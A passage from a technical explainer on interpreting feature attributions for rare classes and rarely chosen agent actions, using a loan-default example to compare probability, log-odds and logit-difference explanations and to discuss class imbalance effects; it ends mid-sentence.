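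With only two classes, the two probability slopes are equal in size and opposite in sign. If the lender merged on-time and late payment into "no default", the slopes for Ana's income would be −0.03 for default and +0.03 for no default. Explaining the common outcome would therefore give the lender no more information than explaining the improbable one.

### Attributions that must add up to a small change

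Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can find effects that the slope at one point misses, but completeness requires their attributions to sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input. If a class's probability rises from 0.004 at the baseline to 0.010 at the input, the attributions sum to 0.006. Single attributions can be larger if they cancel each other, but most will probably appear as 0.00 in a table rounded to two decimals. Shrikumar and colleagues state the rule for whichever output the analyst picks, so a different output gives a different total.

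The log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, rise by 0.92 over the same interval, because the odds grow by a factor of 2.5. A rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.506 also gives probability attributions that sum to 0.006, but it adds only 0.024 to the log-odds. A lender that sets aside money for expected losses may care only about the 0.006, but someone who wants to know what made a rare outcome more likely would want to tell the two cases apart.

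Path methods also divide the total among the features differently for each output. Suppose a model predicts even odds of default at the baseline. Income lowers the log-odds by 3 along the first half of the path, and age lowers them by another 3 along the second half. Integrated gradients of the log-odds give each feature −3. The probability falls from 0.500 to 0.047 in the first half and to 0.002 in the second, so integrated gradients of the probability give income −0.453 and age −0.045. Both features divide the odds by about 20, but income gets a larger attribution because it acts first, when the probability has further to fall.

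Using a baseline from the class in question avoids small attribution totals without changing the output being explained. The default probability rises by 0.005 from the average applicant to Ana, but falls by 0.62 from Ben to Ana. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) build a method on this idea for images. They train a generative model to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another, and keep the result only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. Then they attribute the difference between the two images. On three image datasets, this located the distinguishing features better than the usual methods. Ben's default probability would fall short of their threshold, so the lender would need to find or generate an applicant with a higher one.

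### Starting LRP from a probability

LRP normally starts from the logit, which is −1.8 for Ana's default. If an analyst starts from her default probability of 0.016 instead and keeps the same rules, every score is multiplied by 0.016/(−1.8), or about −0.009. With the bias in the denominators, income goes from −3.6 to +0.032, age from −2.0 to +0.018 and self-employment from +0.8 to −0.007. The scores become tiny, and their signs flip because the logit is negative, so a reader would conclude that Ana's income counts towards default.

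Scaling the starting amount also adds no information about the other classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant where LRP gave the same map for both animals. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) start from all the classes at once, giving the target class $t$ the amount $p_t(1-p_t)$ and every other class $n$ the amount $-p_t p_n$. For Ana's default, these amounts are +0.0160 for default, −0.0144 for on-time payment and −0.0016 for late payment. They sum to zero, so evidence that supports every class equally tends to cancel.

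All three amounts still contain the factor 0.016. Iwana and colleagues divide each map by its largest value before displaying it, which removes the factor. Their maps separated zebras from other animals in the same photograph, but the method did poorly on a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", where the sauce was a minor part of the scene. They explain that the other classes overwhelmed the target, and a low-probability class seems likely to have the same problem.

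### What the predictions do not reveal about a logit

Explaining the logit removes the factor $p_c$ altogether. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function $t(x)$ to all of them leaves every probability unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

Suppose the lender adds 1.2 × income to each of its three logits. The income weights change from 0.8, −0.1 and −1.2 to 2.0, 1.1 and 0. Every applicant keeps the same probabilities, but income now has a weight of zero for default, so every method described so far gives income a score of zero when explaining the default logit. If the lender added 2 × income instead, higher income would appear to raise the risk of default.

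Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the gradients of the logits but not those of the probabilities. In a second paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), they demonstrate the effect on a pretrained image network. They summed the activations at the top left corner of the last feature maps, multiplied the sum by ten and added it to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits moved to the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change.

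That alteration was deliberate, and Lerma and Lucas say only that ordinary training could conceivably produce something similar. The arithmetic suggests that it does to some extent. For each training row, the update to the last layer's weights for class $k$ is proportional to $p_k - y_k$, which sums to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of those weights over the classes, so the part that all the logits share keeps its random starting weights. A penalty on large weights shrinks this part towards zero. Without one, two networks with nearly the same predictions could give different logit attributions. Neither paper tests how large the difference is in trained tabular networks.

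### Comparing five outputs

The difference between two logits removes the shared function, because $t(x)$ cancels. It is also easy to interpret, since

$$z_a - z_b = \ln \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The logit for default minus the logit for on-time payment has a slope of −2.0 with respect to Ana's income, so another thousand euros a month would divide the ratio of her default probability to her on-time probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The log-odds similarly compare default with all the other outcomes together. The log-probability, $\ln p_c$, is related to the training loss, which for a borrower who defaulted is usually minus the log-probability of default.

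The table lists the plain gradients of five outputs for Ana's default. "Kept" means the softmax doesn't push the gradient towards zero, although the gradient may still be near zero if the network itself is flat.

| Output explained | Income | Age | Self-employed | Probability near 0 | Probability near 1 | Affected by a shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.030 | −0.0012 | +0.018 | Vanishes | Vanishes | No |
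| Log-probability | −1.88 | −0.075 | +1.12 | Kept | Vanishes | No |
| Log-odds | −1.91 | −0.076 | +1.14 | Kept | Kept | No |
| Default logit | −1.2 | −0.05 | +0.8 | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Default logit minus on-time logit | −2.0 | −0.08 | +1.2 | Kept | Kept | No |

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends the log-odds over the log-probability for a different task, tracing a language model's output back to its training examples. The gradient of the log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the output's probability, so it shrinks toward zero as $p$ approaches 1. The gradient of the log-odds doesn't have this factor. For an improbable class, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the two gradients are nearly the same, as in Ana's numbers.

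For any one applicant, the first three rows of the table are proportional to each other, so they rank the features identically. This may explain why Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between log-probabilities and probabilities in Grad-CAM, since proportional heatmaps look the same once each is scaled to its own maximum. The choice did matter for a version of Grad-CAM that follows a path, because the probability changes along the path.

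In a network with a single sigmoid output, a common design for yes/no predictions, the logit already equals the log-odds, so no such comparison is needed. Wang and Wang (2022) prove in *Why Not Other Classes?* that, under gradient descent, the difference between the two sets of weights in a two-class softmax network corresponds to the single set in a sigmoid network.

With a logarithmic output, a large attribution can describe a change in probability too small to affect any decision. A rise in probability from one in a million to ten in a million adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 0.09 to 0.50. The lender should therefore print the probabilities at the baseline and the input next to the scores.

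### Why this class and not another?

Explanations that compare a class with its alternatives are called contrastive. Wang and Wang argue that people who ask why a classifier chose a class usually mean "and not another one". They compare three ways of subtracting the other classes, shown here for Ana's income and default:

| Contrast | What it subtracts | Result for income |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The plain average over the other classes | −1.2 − 0.35 = −1.55 |
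| Max | The most probable other class | −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0 |
| Weighted | The other classes, weighted by their probabilities | −1.2 − 0.71 = −1.91 |

With hundreds of classes, the mean contrast changes little because the other classes tend to cancel out. The max contrast ignores all but one alternative, and its explanations for the two most probable classes are exact opposites. Wang and Wang prefer the weighted contrast and prove that, for gradient methods, it is equivalent to explaining the probability, up to a constant factor. The weighted contrast is the bracketed term in the formula with $p_c(1-p_c)$, and it equals the gradient of the log-odds. For Ana's default, the constant is 0.016, which makes the probability gradient too small to read, while the weighted contrast is still readable.

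The question should determine the contrast. If Ana wants to know why she is unlikely to default, the lender can explain the log-odds of default. If a loan officer asks why the network expects her to pay on time instead of defaulting, the lender can explain the difference between those two logits. With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients of this difference are −1.00 for income, +0.40 for age and +0.96 for self-employment. For the default logit alone they were −0.60, +0.25 and +0.64, so income replaces self-employment as the feature with the largest attribution in magnitude. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about agents in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noting that attributing the chosen action does not explain why it beat the others.

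### What experiments on images found

In an example from Wang and Wang, a network misclassified a photograph of a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, giving the albatross a probability of 0.22. Blurring the pixels that counted against the albatross should raise that probability. When they chose the pixels with Grad-CAM on the logit, it fell to 0.01, because the same parts of the bird supported both species. When they used the weighted contrast, it rose to 0.84.

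*Why Not Other Classes?* repeated the test on five datasets of similar-looking classes. On bird photographs, the second most probable class held on average 29 per cent of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only the pixels with positive Grad-CAM scores for that class raised its share to 41 per cent when the scores explained the logit and 78 per cent when they explained the weighted contrast. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, wrote their own code, trained their own network and obtained 46 and 76 per cent. They confirmed the main results, although their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals.

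These tests measure changes in probability, which favours explanations computed from the probability. They also include only images whose second class had a probability above 0.1, which would have excluded Ana's default, at 0.016.

Other evidence for explaining the probability has similar limits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that its method scored worse with the logit in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.13 on average, though the ranking of methods stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas consider path methods less prone to vanishing gradients and also recommend using probabilities with them. This works if the class becomes probable somewhere on the path, but if the probability goes from 0.004 to 0.010 and stays low in between, every gradient on the path is small.

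Cai proposes explaining the sum $z_c + \ln p_c$ as a compromise. The log-probability supplies the contrast between classes, and the logit keeps the gradient from vanishing when the network is confident. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, explaining the cat's logit also highlighted the dog, while explaining the sum did not. For an improbable class, though, the gradient of the log-probability doesn't vanish, so adding the logit is unnecessary and brings back the shared function. Adding 1.2 × income to every logit changes the sum's slope with respect to Ana's income from −3.08 to −1.88.

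On arithmetic grounds, then, log-odds or logit differences are better suited to an improbable outcome in a table, but the experiments mostly concern likely classes in photographs. Whichever output the lender prefers, it should check which one its software explains. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so tools such as Captum often apply integrated gradients to the logit, although the method's original paper applied it to the probability. The lender can check by summing the attributions, which by completeness should equal the change in the explained output. Between the average applicant and Ana, they sum to 0.29 if the software explains the default logit and 0.005 if it explains the probability.

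### How an average hides a rare effect

Analysts often average attributions over many rows to see which features matter overall. Suppose a feature scores 0.4 in 1 per cent of the rows and 0.002 in the rest:

$$0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.002 \approx 0.006$$

A feature that scores 0.01 in every row would rank higher, although it never matters much. In the lender's data, the 1 per cent would be 100 borrowers, possibly the ones the lender wants to understand. Using absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling but doesn't prevent this dilution. The median would be 0.002, which is even less informative.

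Averaging probability gradients over rows implicitly weights each row by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.23 for Ben and 0.016 for Ana, so a row like Ben's counts about 14 times as much as one like Ana's. Averaging over classes also reduces the influence of improbable ones. In the example with classes A, B and C, class C contributes less than 2 per cent of the total absolute slope, although its logit is the steepest.

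The lender can instead average over the relevant borrowers and report how many there are. In the example, the average over the 100 borrowers is 0.4, but the result depends on how the lender selects them. If it takes everyone with a high predicted probability of default, it selects people whose features pushed the probability up, so scores in favour of default will be overrepresented. If it takes everyone who defaulted, the group includes people to whom the network gave a low probability of default, perhaps because it never learned the pattern. A plot of all the scores, with one point per borrower, avoids having to select borrowers and shows the small group directly.

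### What rescaling can and cannot restore

Another common remedy is to divide each class's scores by the largest absolute score in that class. Ana's default scores of −0.030, −0.0012 and +0.018 become −1, −0.04 and +0.60. The scaled scores are easy to read, and for a single applicant's plain gradients they have the same signs and relative sizes as the log-odds gradients.

Rescaling removes any information about how strongly the features affect each class, because every class now has a largest score of 1. It also enlarges errors along with the scores. Suppose that each score contains an error of about 0.002, whatever the class:

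| Largest score in the class | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.107 (Ana, on-time payment) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.030 (Ana, default) | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.003 (a still less probable class) | 0.002 | 0.67 |

Rescaling the scores to a common range from −1 to 1 doesn't change the ratio of score to error, but it makes the last class look as well explained as the first. If no feature affects a class at all, rescaling turns the largest random error into a score of 1 or −1.

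The errors to worry about are those that don't shrink with the class's probability at the input. Expected gradients can produce them when the sampled baselines include a few rows where the class is likely. Noise in the logit slopes is less of a problem because the softmax shrinks it together with the scores, and rescaling brings both back to their original proportions.

Suppose the lender samples 100 baselines, most of them like the average applicant, plus a few defaulters like Ben. The sum of Ana's attributions for default then depends on how many defaulters the sample happens to contain:

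| Defaulters among 100 baselines | Sum for the probability | Sum for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.005 | +0.34 |
| 1 | −0.002 | +0.29 |
| 3 | −0.014 | +0.19 |

When the lender explains the probability, a single defaulter in the sample can change the sign of a score, and rescaling cannot correct this. Scores for the log-odds also vary between samples, but they keep their sign because one defaulter does not outweigh 99 ordinary borrowers. The lender can check for such errors by repeating the calculation with new samples and comparing the unscaled scores. If the scores change by as much as their own size, the lender should draw more samples or explain the log-odds before rescaling.

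## Telling a low-probability class from a poorly learned one

Explaining the log-odds makes Ana's default scores large enough to read, but the network may still have learned the wrong pattern for default. Her probability of 0.016 may be low simply because defaults are rare, or because 150 defaults were too few for the network to learn what defaulters have in common. A list of probability attributions can look the same in both cases.

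### What rarity does to an ideal classifier

Suppose a classifier knew exactly how the features are distributed in each class. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in the rare class, and let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be the densities of the features in the rare and the common class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

How common the class is affects only the first term on the right, the log prior odds, which doesn't depend on the features. Making a class rarer therefore lowers every example's log-odds by the same amount. It leaves every slope unchanged because the slopes come entirely from the second term, the log-likelihood ratio.

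Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in the common class and 2 in the rare one. The log-likelihood ratio of the rare class to the common one is $2x - 2$, which has slope 2 everywhere and equals zero at $x = 1$.

| | Class makes up 50% of cases | Class makes up 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at $x = 1$ | 0 | −4.6 |
| Probability at $x = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
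| Slope of the log-odds | 2 | 2 |
| Slope of the probability at $x = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Value of $x$ where the probability reaches 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Recall with a cut-off of 0.5 | 84% | 10% |

Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier assigns to that class. The ideal classifier, the best that can be built from this feature, has a recall of only 10 per cent on the rare class because few members have a value of $x$ high enough to outweigh the −4.6. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 raises recall to 84 per cent, but the classifier then also flags 16 per cent of the common class.

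Integrated gradients of the log-odds also stay the same for a given baseline, because they use only the slopes. However, the derivation assumes that the members of each class have the same mix of features no matter how common the class is. A recession that makes defaults more common probably also changes who defaults, and then the correct slopes change too.

### Too few examples

A network doesn't know the densities and has to learn the slope from data. In the example, the slope equals the difference between the two class means, so an analyst could estimate it from two sample averages. With $n_1$ rare and $n_0$ common cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$:

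| Rare cases | Common cases | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.32 |

Rarity makes this estimate less certain but does not bias it. Its precision depends mainly on the number of rare cases, so adding a million common ones barely helps.

In a small class, an irrelevant feature can also have the same value for every member by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant yes/no feature that is "yes" half of the time in both classes. The probability that it has the same value in all $n$ members of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$. With eight defaulters, that is 1 in 128, so in a table with 100 such columns, more likely than not at least one will have the same value for all eight. Adding borrowers who repaid can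 weaken the coincidence, because the column takes both values equally often among them, but it can't remove it, since no defaulter in the data has the other value.

A feature is practically certain not to match all 150 defaulters by chance, but a misleading feature can also accompany a class for other reasons. Hackstein and Bender built a set of tissue images in which 90 per cent of the 100 rare-class images came from one hospital, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The network relied partly on colour differences between hospitals. Adding common-class images improved accuracy up to a moderate ratio of common to rare images, but accuracy fell again at 30 to 1.

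Giving the rare class more weight doesn't solve this problem, because a column that matches all eight defaulters still matches them when each one counts 60 times. Hackstein and Bender tested a different method, though only on images. They alter images until the classifier's prediction changes, get the correct labels from a teacher, and continue training on the results. In a test on smiling faces, with 100 rare-class images and a ratio of 30 to 1, this raised the F1 score from 81.3 to 88.4 per cent compared with balanced batches alone. But the teacher was a network trained on better data, standing in for a human expert, so some of the gain probably came from that extra information.

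### Training that starts with the common class

Rarity also affects the course of training. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, split each training update into the part that comes from each class. A small step of gradient descent reduces the loss on the rare class only if

$$1 + C \cos\alpha > 0$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradients of the two classes, and $C$ is the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class. If the lengths are equal, any angle below 180 degrees will do. The lender has 60 on-time borrowers for every defaulter. If each borrower has a similar influence at the start, $C$ is about 60 and the angle must be below 91 degrees. When the two classes pull even slightly against each other, the network gets worse at recognising defaults.

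Francazi and colleagues observed this in an experiment also with a 60 to 1 ratio. Within the first pass through the data, recall rose to 1 for the common class and fell to 0 for the rare one. They also trained with a version of gradient descent that gives both classes' gradients the same length. After about 200 passes, it had beaten the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. The handicap fades as the network learns the common class, because $C$ depends on the current gradients, not directly on the class sizes.

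*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) offers a related explanation, worked out exactly for linear networks. These networks first learn a constant output that ignores the input and favours the majority class. If training stopped in this phase, the log-odds would barely change with the input, and every attribution would be close to zero whichever output the lender explained.

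In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found the same early failure on tabular data. They trained networks on 30 two-class datasets in which the smaller class made up 0.8 to 35 per cent of the rows. On most of them, recall for the smaller class dropped to zero in the first epochs and later climbed to nearly 100 per cent on the training data. It was generally much lower on the test data. Low test recall alone could reflect overlapping classes, as with the ideal classifier, but the gap between training and test recall points to overfitting.

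One network-intrusion dataset was among the most imbalanced but avoided the early drop, because its classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same speed. A protein dataset with under 1 per cent of its rows in the smaller class also avoided the drop, probably because that class still had about 1,300 rows. A dataset with only seven rare cases among 281 rows did show the drop, but its test recall means little because a fifth of the data would contain only one or two of those cases. Oversampling, which repeats rows from the smaller class, improved recall across the datasets but left a large gap on the most imbalanced ones. It also reduced recall somewhat in the larger class.

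### Small weights, strong features and merged classes

In a network with hidden layers, the last layer computes each logit from the same hidden features $h(x)$, using a separate weight vector $w_c$ for each class:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} = w_c \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

If a rare class ends up with a short weight vector, its logit gradient may be small as well. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that classes with more training images had longer weight vectors. When they retrained only the last layer, showing it every class equally often, the lengths became nearly equal and accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images rose from 7.7 to 27.0 per cent. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) reports the same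 pattern on another image dataset, and *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) names these unequal lengths as a source of bias towards common classes.

Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance might not harm the hidden features, but Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*. Their network averaged 92.7 per cent accuracy across the classes when trained on balanced images, but 72.6 per cent when the smallest class had 50 images and the largest 5,000. Retraining the last layer on the full balanced data raised accuracy to only about 78.5 per cent, so most of the loss came from the hidden features. The studies are compatible because Kang and colleagues compared ways of sampling the same imbalanced data, while Dablain and colleagues gave their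 balanced network 100 times as many images of the smallest class. That network's advantage therefore reflects the scarcity of examples as well as the imbalance.

Dablain and colleagues also show why the length of a weight vector is a poor guide to what an explanation will look like. The small classes had smaller weights but responded strongly to a few features. The ten largest weights summed to 7.5 for the largest class and 4.5 for the smallest. But a hidden feature contributes its weight times its activation to a logit, and the largest single contribution averaged 8.3 in the four smallest classes, compared with 2.6 in the six larger ones. For more than 90 per cent of the training images in those four classes, two hidden features were enough to beat the runner-up class.

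Those responses were less dependable on new data. On test images the network misclassified, many of the main features for the small classes were only about half as active as in training. The lender should therefore compute attributions for defaulters the network hasn't seen, because the defaulters in the training data may make the pattern look stronger than it is.

The weight vectors of several rare classes can also merge. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, study a simplified network whose hidden features can take any values within a limit on their size. In their numerical solutions, all the rare classes have the same weight vector once the imbalance passes a certain ratio, an effect they call minority collapse. They prove only that the vectors converge as the ratio goes to infinity, but they observed the collapse at finite ratios in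 image networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Suppose the lender splits its 150 defaults into 50 each from fraud, illness and unemployment. After a collapse, the difference between the fraud and illness logits would have a slope of zero for every feature, so no attribution method could explain why the network predicts one rather than the other. The difference between the default and repayment logits could still be informative. A collapsed network also fails to separate the rare classes in its training data, so the problem is easy to detect.

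### Predictions that rest on a constant

In *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) found that explanations were worse for the common class, even though the network had seen more examples of it. They studied a network that predicts 40 attributes of a face, each with a single logit that is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". For each attribute, they marked the region where the evidence should be and measured how much of the Grad-CAM heat fell inside it.

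In the training photographs, 2.3 per cent of the people were bald. When the network predicted "bald", 74 per cent of the heatmap's intensity fell on the expected region, but when it predicted "not bald", 0.1 per cent did. The heatmaps for common answers were often empty or highlighted the corners of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network relied on its bias term, a constant that makes "no" the default answer, and used the corners as a second constant.

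They then trained a second network that gave more weight to the rarer answer for each attribute:

| Baldness | Original network | Reweighted network |
|---|---|---|
| Bald people missed | 19.1% | 2.5% |
| Others wrongly called bald | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Heat on the expected region, "bald" | 74% | 69% |
| Heat on the expected region, "not bald" | 0.1% | 43% |

The study covers one network design and a squared-error loss, although Zhang and colleagues report that early experiments with the more common cross-entropy loss were consistent with its findings.

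A classifier can be right to rely on a constant. In the example with two normal distributions, the feature is neutral at $x = 1$, so the ideal classifier's probability of 0.01 for the rare class comes entirely from its constant of −4.6. An empty heatmap may also come from Grad-CAM itself, which drops negative evidence. A network that recognises baldness from a few positive signs and otherwise predicts "not bald" has no positive evidence for "not bald" to display. Relying on the corners is harder to defend, because they contain nothing relevant to baldness.

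The same effect can make a table of attributions misleading. The default logit minus the on-time logit is −4.36 for the average applicant and −4.00 for Ana, so with the average applicant as the baseline, her attributions sum to +0.36. A reader who sees only the attributions would think the network predicts that Ana will default, although it gives on-time payment a probability of 0.886. Most of Ana's logit difference comes from the baseline output, which is another reason to print that output next to the attributions.

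### Three checks, in order

The lender can check recall first, then the slopes, and train a second network last. Recall comes first because if the network cannot identify defaulters, its attributions explain little about default, however clear they are.

The lender should measure recall for each class on borrowers left out of training and compare it with recall on the training data. Even an ideal classifier would look poor at a cut-off of 0.5, so the share of defaults, 1.5 per cent, is a better cut-off. The area under the ROC curve does not require one. If the lender sets aside a fifth of its data, it has about 30 defaults to test on, so a measured recall of 70 per cent could easily mean a true recall of 55 or 85 per cent.

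**Size of the logit gradients.** To cancel any function that all the logits share, the lender can subtract the on-time logit from each of the others. It can then multiply each slope by the feature's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 1,000 euros, 12 years and 0.4 for occupation, the slopes are:

| Compared with on-time payment | Income | Age | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment (850 cases) | −0.90 | −0.48 | +0.24 |
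| Default (150 cases) | −2.00 | −0.96 | +0.48 |

Default is much rarer than late payment, but its slopes are about twice as steep. Ana's tiny probability scores therefore come from the softmax and not from a flat function. Steep slopes don't prove that the network has learned a class well, since a network that has memorised 150 defaulters can also have very steep slopes. In a deeper network, the slopes vary between applicants, so the lender should look at many rows.

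**A reweighted network.** The lender trains a second network in which each default counts 60 times and each late payment 10.6 times, so that all three outcomes have equal total weight. In an ideal classifier, this would raise the default logit by $\ln 60 = 4.09$ and the late-payment logit by 2.36, both relative to on-time payment, without changing the slopes. Any difference in the slopes must come from something else, such as limited data, the penalty on large weights, the length of training, or a network too simple to fit the true pattern.

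The comparison must use logit differences or log-odds. If the second network had the same slopes as the first and differed only in its constants, Ana's probability of default would still rise from 0.016 to 0.34, and the slope of that probability with respect to income would go from −0.03 to −0.34. A lender comparing probability attributions would see income become 11 times more important and might wrongly think that the network had learned to use it.

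| Check | Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for defaults | Low in training and test data | The network cannot pick out defaulters | Whether training failed or the classes overlap |
| | High in training, low in test data | Overfitting | Which features are responsible |
| | High in both | The network has found a usable pattern | Whether the pattern is a coincidence of this lender's data |
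| Slopes of the logit difference | Clear, with tiny probability slopes | The softmax made the scores small | Whether the slopes are right |
| | Near zero | The function is flat for these applicants | Whether the features don't matter, the applicants are far past a threshold, or training failed |
| Reweighted network | Similar slopes | The pattern doesn't depend on the class weights | Whether both networks learned the same error from the same 150 defaults |
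| | Different slopes | The pattern depends on the weights or on chance | Which network is closer to the truth |

To separate the effect of the loss weights from chance, the lender also needs to know how much the slopes vary when it retrains the original network with the same loss weights. Similar slopes are weak evidence if both networks fit every training row almost perfectly. The update from a row is proportional to its error, so changing the loss weights has little effect on the updates once the errors are near zero.

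Accuracy measures may not show that reweighting has changed what a network learned. In *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features*, Khakzar, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on chest X-rays with an ordinary loss and with three losses that adjust for imbalance. The area under the ROC curve was about the same for all four. But in 23 of 24 comparisons, the adjusted networks had more internal responses that overlapped the areas radiologists had marked as diseased. Their heatmaps also covered more of both the marked areas and the healthy tissue around them.

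The reweighted network is therefore a different model, and its attributions don't explain decisions that the original one made. If the original network scored Ana's application, the lender has to explain that network, even if the reweighted network's attributions for default are more sensible. The lender can use and explain the reweighted network for future applications. In that case, the lender should subtract 4.09 from the default logit and 2.36 from the late-payment logit before computing probabilities, or it will greatly overstate how many borrowers will default.

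## Explaining actions that an agent rarely selects

A classifier learns from records that contain the right answer, but a reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards only for the actions it tries, so it learns little about actions it seldom takes. Explanations of those actions can therefore be less reliable, both because the agent has had little training on them and because it assigns them small probabilities.

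Suppose the lender trains an agent to handle overdue loans. Each month the agent observes a borrower's row of features, the state $s$, and waits, sends a reminder or reschedules the loan. The reward is the money received minus the cost of the action, in hundreds of euros. A policy-based agent computes a logit for each action, converts these into probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ with a softmax, and samples an action from them. A value-based agent, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), predicts an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and usually takes the action with the highest value.

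The state value $V(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. What remains is the advantage of the action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

### How a softmax policy learns about improbable actions

In its basic form, policy-gradient training draws an action $a$, estimates its advantage from the rewards that follow, and changes each logit $z_b$ in proportion to $A(s,a)\,\partial \ln \pi(a|s)/\partial z_b$. That derivative is $1-\pi_b$ for the action drawn and $-\pi_b$ for every other action. Averaging over the actions that the agent might draw gives the expected change:

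$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_b] \propto \pi_b(1-\pi_b)A_b - \sum_{a \neq b} \pi_a \pi_b A_a = \pi_b\Big(A_b - \sum_a \pi_a A_a\Big) = \pi_b A_b$$

The last step holds because the advantages, weighted by the probabilities, sum to zero. For one overdue borrower, the numbers might be:

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Expected change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Remind | 0.49 | +1 | +0.49 |
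| Reschedule | 0.01 | +1 | +0.01 |

Rescheduling is as good as a reminder here, but its logit rises 49 times more slowly. Most of that rise comes from the rare occasions when the agent reschedules, each of which raises the logit by 0.99 units. Otherwise, the logit moves by 0.01 up or down. In 100 visits to states like this one, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of never rescheduling.

A classifier corrects a wrongly tiny probability faster than a policy does. Each defaulted loan in the training data pushes the default logit up with a gradient of $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. This gradient is close to 1 when $p$ is tiny, and the loan is in the data whether or not the network predicted the default. A policy that wrongly gives an action a tiny probability seldom selects it, so it seldom produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

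The factor $\pi_b$ appears again in the explanation, because the softmax shrinks the slope of any improbable output. Explaining the log-odds removes the factor there but can't undo its effect on training. In a single-layer policy, the weight of feature $x_i$ in the logit changes by $\pi_b A_b x_i$ on average, so the log-odds may have a noticeable slope that training has barely changed.

An improbable action isn't necessarily untrained. A new policy typically gives all three actions a probability of about a third, so something must have pushed rescheduling down to 0.01. The agent may have tried it often with poor results, or it may have had a few unlucky results early on and stopped trying it. In both cases, the agent partly learned the slopes when it visited other states and handled the months after rescheduling badly. In a network with hidden layers, training on the other actions also keeps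 changing the features that all the logits share.

The log-odds also don't measure how bad an action is. Suppose each state had its own logits and the agent had two actions, one worse than the other by a constant $\Delta$. After a long training time $t$, the expected updates would lower the log-odds of the worse action to about $-\ln(2\Delta t)$. If that action were ten times as harmful, its log-odds would be only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ lower. A reader who wants to know how much money is at stake needs the action values.

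Like a rare class, an action can be rare overall but likely in a particular state. The agent might reschedule only one loan in 100, but do so with a probability of 0.95 when the borrower has lost their job. It then has little experience of rescheduling, but that experience is concentrated in the states where rescheduling matters.

### Action values mix the state with the choice

A DQN has no softmax, so the gradient for a rarely chosen action need not be close to zero, and it can be large even when it is based on little data. DQN agents commonly take a random action in a small share of steps to explore. If that share is 5 per cent and there are three actions, 1,000 visits to similar states include about 967 tries of the preferred action and 17 of each alternative. If the total future reward has a standard deviation of 10, the average over 17 tries has a standard error of 2.4, compared with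 0.3 for the preferred action.

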